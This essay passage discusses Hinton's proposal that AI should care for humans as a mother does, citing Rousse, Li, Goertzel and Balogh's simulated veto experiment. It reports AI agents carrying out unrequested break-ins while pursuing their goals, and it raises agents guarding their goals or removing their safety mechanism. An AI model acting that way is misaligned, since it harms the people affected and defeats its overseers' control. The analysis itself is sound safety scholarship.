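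An AI that cared for everyone could still harm them. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, points out that caring, in the basic sense that things matter to someone, is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. He says that ethical care also has to respect people's autonomy and avoid dominating them. He draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, for whom a good caregiver helps the other person become able to act independently, and on Brian Christian, who warns that AI carers could in effect spoil us. Unlike babies, who grow up, people whom machines looked after completely might gradually lose the ability to run their own affairs. For example, if machines kept hospitals stocked for twenty years, the staff might forget how to order saline.

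Others reject the premise that AI needs to be like a parent. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who shared a panel with Hinton in August 2026, objected to "fear-mongering" and described AI as a powerful tool that does harm if people use it badly (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In the same report, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel calls the agents behind the summer's break-ins "amoral" rather than evil, because they were only trying to complete their goals. He also wants developers to make AI care about humanity. Nobody had asked for the break-ins, so a better-behaved user would not have prevented them, and the comparison with an ordinary tool is therefore incomplete.

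The hardest part of Hinton's proposal concerns machines that can rewrite themselves. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026) reports that he told a science festival in Tenerife in October that a mother whose baby is crying may wish she could sleep, but would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. He thinks developers should likewise design an AI that could delete its care for people but would not want to. This treats Bostrom's point that agents tend to protect their final goals as a reason for hope. It works only if the care is already strong and directed at the right thing, because an agent would protect a slightly wrong version just as firmly.

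When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on his mother-child proposal had begun, he answered, "Not really." Balogh (2026) has since begun this work in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, using a very small simulated world. People in it become thirsty, and a network can either bring them water, which is sometimes poisoned, or continue a task that earns it a reward. In Balogh's version, the network begins as the child, and a "mother" network teaches it which actions are acceptable before leaving.

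Balogh proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to another person, the learner will develop in the same way whatever counts as harm. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward. How designers combine care with that reward also matters. Suppose they multiply the value of each action to the learner by a score for how acceptable it is, and neglecting a thirsty person scores 0.2 while helping scores 1. If helping is worth 10 to the learner and neglect is worth 20, the learner helps, because the products are 10 for helping and 4 for neglect. If its own task becomes more rewarding and neglect is worth 100, the product for neglect rises to 20 and the learner neglects the person. Balogh instead uses a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the learner compares the rest, so no reward is large enough to make it choose them.

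In 486 test episodes, networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm, even while they kept learning. But Balogh had specified in advance every kind of situation they could meet, using 27 roles in the main construction, and had protected the veto from change. A hospital group offers far more than 27 kinds of situation. The veto also differs from the instinct in Hinton's example because it holds regardless of the network's motives. Balogh has no general result showing that a network able to remove the mechanism would keep it.
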